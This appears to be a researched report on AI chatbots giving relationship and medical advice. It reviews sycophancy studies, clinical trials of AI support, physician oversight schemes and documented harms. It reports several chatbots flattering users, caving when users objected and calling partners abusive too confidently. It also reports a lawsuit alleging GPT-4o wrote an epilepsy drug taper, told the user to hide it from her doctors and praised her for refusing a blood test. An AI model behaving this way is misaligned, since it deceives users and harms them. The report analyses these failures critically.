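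The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

But Claude graded Claude's responses, and it may miss faults that it also commits. The conversations also came from users who had pressed a feedback button, and these users may not be typical. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models.

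Anthropic had earlier searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In them, Claude called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" with complete certainty, according to Infobae. It also drafted confrontational messages that some users sent and later regretted, Главком reports. Guyot writes only that users seemed to have sent the messages, because the researchers couldn't confirm from the conversations what had happened.

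Potentially dangerous cases were rare, but in a sample this large they still amount to roughly 150 to 1,500 conversations for each type of risk. Regret is also easy to miss in this kind of data, because someone who sent an angry message, lost the relationship and never mentioned it to Claude again would not be counted.

### The faults OpenAI found in ChatGPT

The leaked OpenAI document describes similar faults. OpenAI's model behaviour team found that ChatGPT could stir up users' emotions, started analysing situations before it had enough context, and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner's love will return. According to Infobae, the document acknowledges that ChatGPT's relationship advice can make things worse.

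Neither Infobae nor Guyot reports how often any of these faults occur, and outsiders can't check how the team looked for them. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults in an internal document.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found one of the same faults in a two-day, 119-person pilot for an experiment on relationship advice. The model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The researchers rewrote its instructions and checked that this had dealt with the problem well enough to go ahead, so this fault, at least, may be fairly easy to reduce.

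OpenAI told the Times that it had worked with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT handle difficult relationship questions. Ámbito connects that test to MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released on 23 September 2026. The connection is plausible because OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) lists "navigating a difficult relationship" among the reasons people turn to AI, but MentalHealthBench covers mental health much more broadly.

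OpenAI's test of AI responses about mental health consists of 1,215 artificial conversations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. For each conversation, two specialists separately wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how much the behaviour would help or harm someone. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about the less serious conversations.

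Just over half of the conversations are non-acute, and the rest involve severe distress or an emergency. The scores are therefore less informative about ordinary quarrels than about crises. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol does the grading, so Diario TI warns against treating the results as independent validation. Even so, OpenAI reports that models still struggle to ask for the right context, which is one of the faults in the leaked document.

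### Whether people follow the advice and feel better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Some participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. An automatic grader rarely flagged the advice as breaking safety guidelines. The researchers contacted participants again after two to three weeks and concluded that the advice had not improved participants' well-being.

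This result is a lack of improvement rather than evidence of harm, so Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* goes too far in using it to argue that people shouldn't bother asking. A single conversation would have to be remarkably good to raise someone's general well-being weeks later, and it might have solved a small problem without doing so. The 75% is also self-reported and combines three subjects, so the rate for relationship advice could be higher or lower.

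The trial strengthens the Stanford result in one respect. If most people act on a chatbot's personal advice, a chatbot that makes them less willing to apologise probably prevents some apologies. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people took moral advice from AI when the reasons it gave were bad.

In one five-day trial, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. One group's chatbot had no record of earlier sessions, another's had a summary of them, and a third's had a summary of a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and became more willing to take its advice.

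In the first two groups, people also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People in the questionnaire group did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a friend, but they did not test this explanation. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused the fall in comfort. Spending a week thinking about relationship problems might have had the same effect.

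*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides the missing comparison, but for AI use in general. The researchers recruited people who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. Blocking these services reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. Most people use AI for many things besides advice, so the benefit may have come from asking colleagues for help at work rather than from asking friends for relationship advice.

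Feeling better during a conversation is also a poor guide to lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that tried to form a personal bond with users to AI that avoided one. The AI that sought a bond raised users' mood by about 2.5 points more, but this benefit shrank with each session, and their psychological and social health did not improve. The trial tested the chatbot's manner rather than its advice, but it may help explain why someone would keep returning to a chatbot that isn't helping their marriage.

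### Evidence that chatbots can help

Readers often prefer a chatbot's advice to a professional's. The experiment with 50 dilemmas from advice columns found this, and *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for couples therapists. In that study, 830 people read replies from therapists and ChatGPT to 18 short descriptions of couples' problems. They could barely tell which replies were ChatGPT's, and generally rated those higher on qualities that matter in therapy, such as empathy.

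This is good evidence that a chatbot can write a reply that sounds like a competent therapist's, but weaker evidence that the reply would help, since the Stanford participants also gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. ChatGPT's replies were also longer, which may have made them look more thoughtful. And a therapist does much of her work by asking questions and watching how two people treat each other over several months, which researchers can't test with a single written reply.

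A more useful test is whether people behave better in an argument afterwards. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that let people practise a conflict with a simulated opponent, try different replies and get feedback based on a theory of conflict resolution. A comparison group studied the same theory from lecture material. Each of the 40 participants then had a live argument with someone working for the researchers. Those who had practised used 67% fewer escalating tactics than the comparison group and about twice as many cooperative ones. The study was small, and arguing with a researcher's assistant is easier than arguing with a spouse, but those who had practised did better even though they had no help from AI during the argument.

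The Stanford experiments can also be read as evidence that chatbot advice can help, because people who talked to the critical chatbot were more willing to make amends. A company could offer a chatbot like that, but nobody knows whether its advice would be better than no advice.

Some couples use a chatbot together to calm an argument. The Michigan Public reporter turned to ChatGPT after she and her boyfriend argued about his anxious thoughts, because she felt they needed a mediator. Part of the benefit may come from stopping to type, in which case a walk might work as well, but we can't tell from these accounts.

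Other accounts describe much worse outcomes. In Futurism's *Poison Tongue*, a husband blames ChatGPT for the collapse of his marriage over about four weeks. ChatGPT heard only his wife's side, and he says it gave no objective analysis and was "only giving her back what she's putting in". His complaint fits the Stanford findings, but readers hear only his side.

AI may slightly help people who are looking for company rather than trying to settle a quarrel. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial, students used a well-being app about three and a half days a week. Their loneliness and sense of belonging improved slightly compared with the control group's, with standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04. Kyle, the New York finance worker, says more women agreed to a second date after he began following AI's suggestions about conversation, according to Dir.bg. But AI based those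 suggestions on recordings he had made of his dates without telling the women, which he now regrets.

### A partner's silence, answered badly and well

An invented example illustrates the difference between good advice and sycophancy. The man whose girlfriend hasn't replied for two days tells a chatbot that they had a small argument, that she is ignoring him to punish him, and that he is thinking of ending the relationship.

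A sycophantic reply might tell him that the silent treatment is emotional manipulation, that he has been very patient, and that he deserves someone who communicates. This sounds kind, but it treats as fact his opinion that the argument was small and his guesses that she is ignoring him on purpose and wants to punish him.

A chatbot can make the same mistake without flattering him. If it simply offers to draft a considerate break-up message, its reply also relies on his version of events, and he may well take the offer as approval.

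In a better reply, the chatbot would start with what he knows, which is that she hasn't answered for two days. It would say that it can't tell why, and neither can he. She might be angry, ill, or waiting for an apology. The chatbot would ask what they argued about, what he said in his last few messages, and whether she has done this before. It would also ask whether he has any reason to worry about her safety, and whether either of them has ever been afraid of the other.

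The AI can sympathise with him without deciding who is right. Two days of silence is hard for most people, and he can reasonably tell her later that he wants them to handle arguments differently. For now, the AI might suggest sending one short message saying he would like to talk when she is ready, then leaving her alone.

Suppose he replies that he called her selfish in front of her friends and has sent her 19 messages since. The argument that seemed small now looks much more serious, and her silence looks less like a punishment. The sycophantic reply would not have brought out these details because it didn't include a question about what happened.

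If he adds no facts and only insists that all his friends think she is punishing him, the chatbot should keep to its answer, because his friends probably heard the story from him. But the chatbot should take it seriously if he says she has told him that she won't speak to him until he stops seeing his brother, because that is new evidence.

The better reply gives him work to do when he wanted an answer, so he may rate it lower and try another chatbot. It can't settle whether he should stay with her, though it may help him find out something that would.

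### When a partner is abusive

Suppose a woman writes that her husband hasn't spoken to her for two days. She says he does this whenever she visits her sister, and that he checks her phone afterwards. She asks how to apologise so that he will talk to her again.

A chatbot trained to bring in the absent person's point of view might suggest to a woman that her husband feels neglected, and help her write him an apology. On the Stanford measures this would count as a success, because she would feel less sure that she was right and more willing to repair the relationship. But if her husband is cutting her off from her family, the reply would help him do it. She might also come to see his control as hurt feelings that she caused.

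Developers who reduce sycophancy need to test separately how a model advises people in abusive relationships. Rewarding the model only for challenging users and encouraging them to make amends could improve its advice on ordinary quarrels but make it more dangerous for people who already blame themselves for a partner's behaviour.

AI can also do harm by labeling a partner abusive too confidently. In some of the 1.5 million conversations Anthropic studied, Claude called partners abusive with more certainty than one person's account could justify. A user who believed this about a partner who was merely bad at arguing might end a relationship that could have recovered. Even when a partner is abusive, telling someone to leave immediately can be dangerous, because violence often gets worse around a separation.

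A chatbot can avoid both errors by asking about specific acts before it interprets anyone's motives. It can ask whether he has threatened her, hurt her or put his hands round her throat, and whether he controls her money or decides whom she sees. It can also ask whether she is afraid of what he will do if she says no. Her answers give only her side, but the chatbot can help her contact a domestic-violence service without judging him. It should also warn her that he may be able to read the conversation, since she has said he checks her phone.

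General safety advice can also fail here. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a research project on high-stakes questions such as stalking and domestic violence, argues that advice must be correct, fit the person's situation, and lead to safe steps they can actually take. The project illustrates this with a deliberately exaggerated chatbot that confidently recommends a VPN, a tool that hides internet traffic, to someone who is being harassed. A VPN wouldn't help a woman whose husband has installed a tracking app on her phone, and removing the app might be unsafe if he would notice and become violent.

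The available tests give some reason for concern. In *AI in relationship counselling* (Vowels, Francois-Walcott and Darwiche, 2024), 20 people each discussed a relationship problem with ChatGPT in a single session. Participants thought highly of its counselling skills, but the researchers found it poor at assessing risk. The model they tested is now old, and 20 sessions can't give a reliable failure rate. But Diario TI reports that OpenAI's much newer results on MentalHealthBench also show that models have difficulty judging urgency.

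A better test would use pairs of messages that differ in one detail. In one version, a woman wants to apologise to a husband who has gone quiet after an argument. In the other, she adds that he has taken her bank card. A good chatbot would help with the first apology, perhaps after a question or two, and would ask about her safety before helping with the second. Researchers should also run a version in which she reveals the detail only if the chatbot asks, because someone who has lived with such treatment for years may not think it worth mentioning.

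## Whether professional oversight makes AI advice safer

Professionals can oversee AI advice in three ways. The AI can advise a clinician, who sees the patient and makes the decision. A clinician can check the AI's advice and approve or change it before the patient sees it. Or the AI can answer patients directly while clinicians audit some of its replies afterwards.

Suppose the woman who feels dizzy on blood-pressure tablets rings a pharmacist who uses an AI tool. The pharmacist can ask what else she takes, and the AI may point out an interaction he had forgotten, so each can catch the other's mistakes. If he only reviews a chatbot's draft, he can stop a message telling her to skip tomorrow's dose. But if the chatbot never asked about her other medicines, he won't know about them unless he contacts her. An audit a week later would be too late to help her, but it could show that the chatbot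 often tells people to skip doses, which nobody would notice from a single conversation.

### AI as a second opinion for the clinician

The largest tests of AI as an adviser to clinicians come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o and checks the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark means optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but doesn't have to act on it.

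In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives results for the main study period, with error rates worked out from the published reductions.

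| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |

These are useful improvements, but the graders still found a treatment error in about half the visits where the clinician had AI. The graders also worked only from notes, so part of the large improvement in history-taking may have come from the tool prompting clinicians to write more down, even if the care stayed the same. When two physicians graded the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

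The tool had little effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to use it. At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

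Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics therefore measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

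Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

The notes improved again in a sample of 2,000 visits, where clinicians with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Most patients get better within two weeks anyway, so better decisions may not have changed the outcome much. The researchers say detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. This trial had 33 such events, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool.

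The trial is good evidence that giving clinicians AI advice did not cause frequent harm at Penda, and that any benefit over two weeks was small. It can't rule out rare harms. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and that the researchers caution that the results may not apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

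In one case, a clinician and AI each supplied something the other lacked. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and says that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". The software could not hear the baby's heart, so its alert was useful only because Njeri could examine him.

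### Approval before the patient sees the advice

Google has tested physician review with AMIE, a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes a patient's history but is not supposed to give personal medical advice. This version writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician can edit all of these, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

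Actors playing patients in 60 invented cases consulted the AI system AMIE and two groups of clinicians working under the same rules. One group was early-career doctors, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Before review, AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the other group. The comparison was probably unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in taking a history by text while withholding their opinions.

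Reviewing physicians accepted AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. But independent physicians judged that the edits had improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The edits did not significantly improve the treatment plans either.

Some of the review was still useful. Physicians often added urgent tests or advised a higher level of care, and they consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. A reviewer with the transcript can find such a mistake. Many other edits only shortened AMIE's long notes, and a grader may have marked an answer down because a physician had removed the reasoning behind it.

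A second study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested AMIE with real patients while a physician watched. The 100 patients had urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The physician could interrupt if someone seemed to be in danger, and talked to each patient afterwards to correct any errors.

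The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one in the patient's record eight weeks later. Blinded graders rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

This is encouraging, but the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. (When nothing goes wrong in n cases, statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit.) The study also had no comparison group without a supervisor, so it doesn't show how much the supervision helped.

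### When review makes advice worse

A reviewer can correct wrong advice but can also spoil good advice. Let a be the chance that the AI's advice is wrong, c the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right advice that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

a × c > (1 − a) × s

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review helps as long as the reviewer introduces errors into less than about 5.6% of the good advice. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%. As AI improves, reviewers need to be more careful about what they change. But this calculation counts every error equally. A reviewer who catches one missed heart attack and makes ten good plans slightly worse is probably still worth having.

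An early trial suggested that doctors may add little to a model's answers, at least on written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians cases to diagnose in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

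Access to a good answer evidently wasn't enough. Some doctors may have distrusted GPT-4, and others may have asked it narrow questions, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case. The cases were already written up, so nobody had to examine a patient or work out what to ask. The result is therefore relevant to a doctor who approves a chatbot's replies from a transcript, but much less relevant to a doctor in a clinic.

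Goh's group got a better result in a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), which asked 92 physicians what to do for a patient rather than what the patient had. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, though they took longer over each case. AI can therefore help doctors make better decisions, but the doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial did not show that they improved on the model's decisions.

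Doctors can also accept bad advice, a form of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, while the researchers planted serious errors in some of the suggestions given to the other group.

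The physicians who received the flawed suggestions averaged about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. Their training didn't fully protect them, even though they were free to ignore the AI. But half the cases contained planted errors, a far higher rate than a good model would have on most questions. Both groups also had AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians do worse with an unreliable model than with none.

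The problem may be worse in real clinics. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, mentions long shifts and diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes someone else has checked. A doctor who has approved 200 good replies in a row may not read the next one closely.

In the Penda trial, by contrast, clinicians often didn't fully follow sound AI advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the AI's advice in only 195 cases, so they didn't fully follow at least 723 of the sound alerts. The clinicians had the patient in front of them and may have had reasons they didn't write down, but the panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases.

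Telling clinicians to trust AI more would reduce the mistakes seen in Nairobi but increase those seen in Pakistan. Clinicians need a way to tell which suggestions are doubtful. Having them write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's is an inexpensive precaution, but it would take longer and they might still change a correct answer.

### Loss of skill

Oversight also depends on clinicians keeping the skills they need to notice an error. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible bowel growths during an examination. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

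In a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI software to detect such growths and 22.4% of those after. This is probably because they had begun to rely on the software to draw their attention to growths. But the study was observational, so changes in the doctors' workload or in which patients were examined with the software may have contributed.

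This software marks spots on a video, which is very different from what a chatbot does. Checking a written diagnosis may or may not keep a doctor's reasoning in better practice than following a highlighted box. In the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts and hardly changed among those who didn't, which is some evidence of learning.

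The clinicians may have become better at medicine or only better at writing notes that met the tool's criteria. A simple test would be to switch the tool off for an occasional week and have physicians grade the visits. This would also show whether a clinic could still work safely if the software failed.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a gradual move from approval to auditing. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to process prescription renewals. The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the program covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that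 it wouldn't intervene.

A patient confirms that they are in Utah and answers the AI's questions about their health. The AI checks their prescription history, then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change the treatment plan, and the pilot excludes controlled drugs and injections. Renewing a prescription is much easier than advising someone with a new symptom, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

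Accounts differ on how physicians are meant to review AI prescription renewals in Utah. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, says physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says they check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says they will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

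Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each drug class is a stronger check than reviewing 250 patients in total. If reviewers found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If there were 20 drug classes, they would review 5,000 renewals, and finding no serious mistakes would lower that limit to 0.06% overall. They would also be much more likely to find a problem that affects only one class.

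In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all the recommendations. Physicians thought 31% of the cases that the AI passed to a doctor were passed on unnecessarily.

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, including about two that neither physician approved. The first reviewer objected that more information was needed, so these renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. But under a 10% audit, reviewers would see only about one in ten such cases, and only after the decision.

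The way the 97% agreement rate was measured also favored the AI. A second physician reviewed only renewals that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews and could see the AI's recommendation, which may have influenced them. The state has begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the Doctronic pilot. It also said that outside testers had found weaknesses someone could exploit deliberately, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. At seven months, physicians were still reviewing the AI's work as part of the pilot's first phase, so the pilot hasn't yet shown how safe the AI is without their review.

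Utah's medical licensing board asked in April for the immediate suspension of the state's AI prescription pilot, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only once it was live. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot stopped. The state did not suspend it, and its AI office later set up a working group with the board.

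Doctronic says it can adjust the AI to pass fewer cases to doctors. This would spare patients some needless delays, but more renewals would go out without a doctor reading them. Before any such change, the state could have physicians review a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendations, to find out how often they would refuse renewals the AI had approved.

### How many reviewers it would take

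OpenAI's figure of more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about healthcare allows a rough estimate of the work involved in approving every reply. If each person had one exchange and a clinician spent two minutes on it, the daily total would be

40,000,000 × 2 minutes = 80,000,000 minutes ≈ 1.3 million hours

Reviewing one company's chatbot replies this way would take about 167,000 clinicians, each working eight hours a day without a break, or about 233,000 if they had weekends off.

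Two minutes may be enough to review an explanation of "haematocrit", but probably not a case with symptoms. Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 60% as long as a full text consultation. If a consultation takes ten minutes, each review would take six, and reviewing everything would need 500,000 clinicians working seven days a week. Those clinicians would have to come from a workforce that already can't see everyone who wants an appointment.

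Live supervision is even harder to expand. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. This may be practical for one insurer's members, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Clinicians therefore could not plausibly review every reply before it is sent, so the safety of a large service would depend on how it chose which replies to review. A random sample can measure the error rate well, but it protects few individuals. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot understated the urgency of 8 emergencies in every 100,000 replies, or 3,200 a day across 40 million. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of replies would see about 32 of them.

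Suppose software could instead pick out the riskiest 1% of replies, and that these included 90% of the dangerous ones, or 2,880 of the 3,200. At two minutes per reply, reviewing them would take about 1,700 clinicians, which would be expensive but possible. But only one in every 139 replies they read would be dangerous, and people who rarely find mistakes tend to stop looking closely.

The software that selects replies for professional review also has to detect dangers the chatbot missed. If it selects replies because the chatbot sounds unsure, it will miss a confident reply that calls a brain haemorrhage a migraine. Selecting by subject would be safer. A company could hold any reply that tells someone with chest pain, a sudden headache or trouble breathing to stay at home, and let explanations of medical terms through without review.

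### What a counsellor adds

A counsellor who only approves a chatbot's relationship advice still has just one person's account of the relationship. Professional approval is therefore probably less useful for advice about a quarrel than for a drug dose, which a pharmacist can check against published limits and the patient's other medicines.

A counsellor can do much more if she sees the couple. She can hear both accounts, notice that one partner answers for the other, and return the following week to a subject they avoided. She can also speak to each of them alone, which matters when one is afraid of the other and won't say so in the same room.

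Trials suggest that couples counselling helps many people. Shadish and Baldwin (2005), in *Effects of Behavioral Marital Therapy*, combined 30 randomised trials of a common form of couples therapy and found a moderate benefit of about 0.6 standard deviations over no treatment. If the results follow a bell curve, the average treated couple did better than about 72% of untreated couples.

The benefit doesn't last for everyone. Christensen and colleagues (2010) followed 134 seriously distressed married couples for five years after one of two kinds of therapy. About half had improved substantially, and roughly a quarter had separated or divorced. Separation isn't always a failure, and the trial had no untreated group. Still, a fair comparison for a chatbot is counselling that works for perhaps half of very unhappy couples and requires both partners to attend.

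Software with a little human help can also improve relationships. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Web-Based OurRelationship Program* (Doss et al., 2016) randomly assigned 300 couples to start an online course immediately or wait. Each partner worked through exercises, and a coach called the couple a few times. Relationship satisfaction rose by about 0.7 standard deviations more among couples who started immediately than among those who waited. The course used fixed exercises rather than AI, and both partners took part, so the result doesn't apply directly to one person asking a chatbot who is right. But it suggests that counsellors might use their time better by calling both partners a few times than by approving hundreds of replies to one of them.

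A trial of a supervised mental-health chatbot is also relevant, though less directly. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Those who used it improved more than those on a waiting list. Staff monitored all users' conversations with Therabot and could step in, so the trial can't show how much the supervision contributed. It also measured symptoms, which could improve without any improvement in a user's marriage.

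To find out whether supervision improves relationship advice, researchers would need to give some people a chatbot alone and others the same chatbot with a counsellor who could intervene. They would also need to ask both partners how they were doing months later, because an outcome that pleased the chatbot's user might leave the other partner worse off.

Supervision is easiest to justify when someone may be in danger, such as a woman who wants to apologise to a husband who checks her phone. A counsellor who noticed the danger would need a safe way to reach her, because a call or email that her husband saw could put her at greater risk. The service should therefore ask her first how and when to make contact.

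## How much harm has been documented, and why it is hard to count

Most tests of AI medical advice used written cases, actors or volunteers who weren't ill, so a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. Evidence of harm to real people comes mainly from lawsuits, surveys and doctors' reports of single cases. It shows that some people have come to serious harm after consulting a chatbot, but it can't show how often this happens.

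### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known medical case. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He didn't mention taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day of being admitted he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric treatment.

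His blood test showed far too much chloride, but bromide can register as chloride in the usual laboratory test. After consulting poison-control specialists, the doctors concluded that he probably had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

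As he recovered, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, but could find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to try removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

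The blood test proved the poisoning, but the doctors never saw the ChatGPT conversation and had to rely on the patient's account of it. He said he had read there that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors thought this suggestion was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but he may have worded his question differently and received a different reply.

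Some news reports describe the case with more certainty than the doctors did. Digital Trends writes that the man "was told" to swap salt for bromide. Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud* says that the missing conversation made it hard to know how to treat him. But according to the clinical report, the doctors suspected bromism and treated him before he told them about ChatGPT. Knowing that he was eating bromide would have helped them more than seeing the conversation, which would mainly have helped someone find out what was wrong with the advice.

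OpenAI referred a reporter to its terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The terms' disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment does not establish whether ChatGPT's reply was reasonable.

### The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death

The case of Bowen Wan is documented much more fully. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October. They accuse the company of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

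Wan took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. After she learned that Amazon would lay her off, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. The lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o wrote her a day-by-day schedule for cutting the dose to zero in about 25 days. It also alleges that the chatbot advised her to hide the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it.

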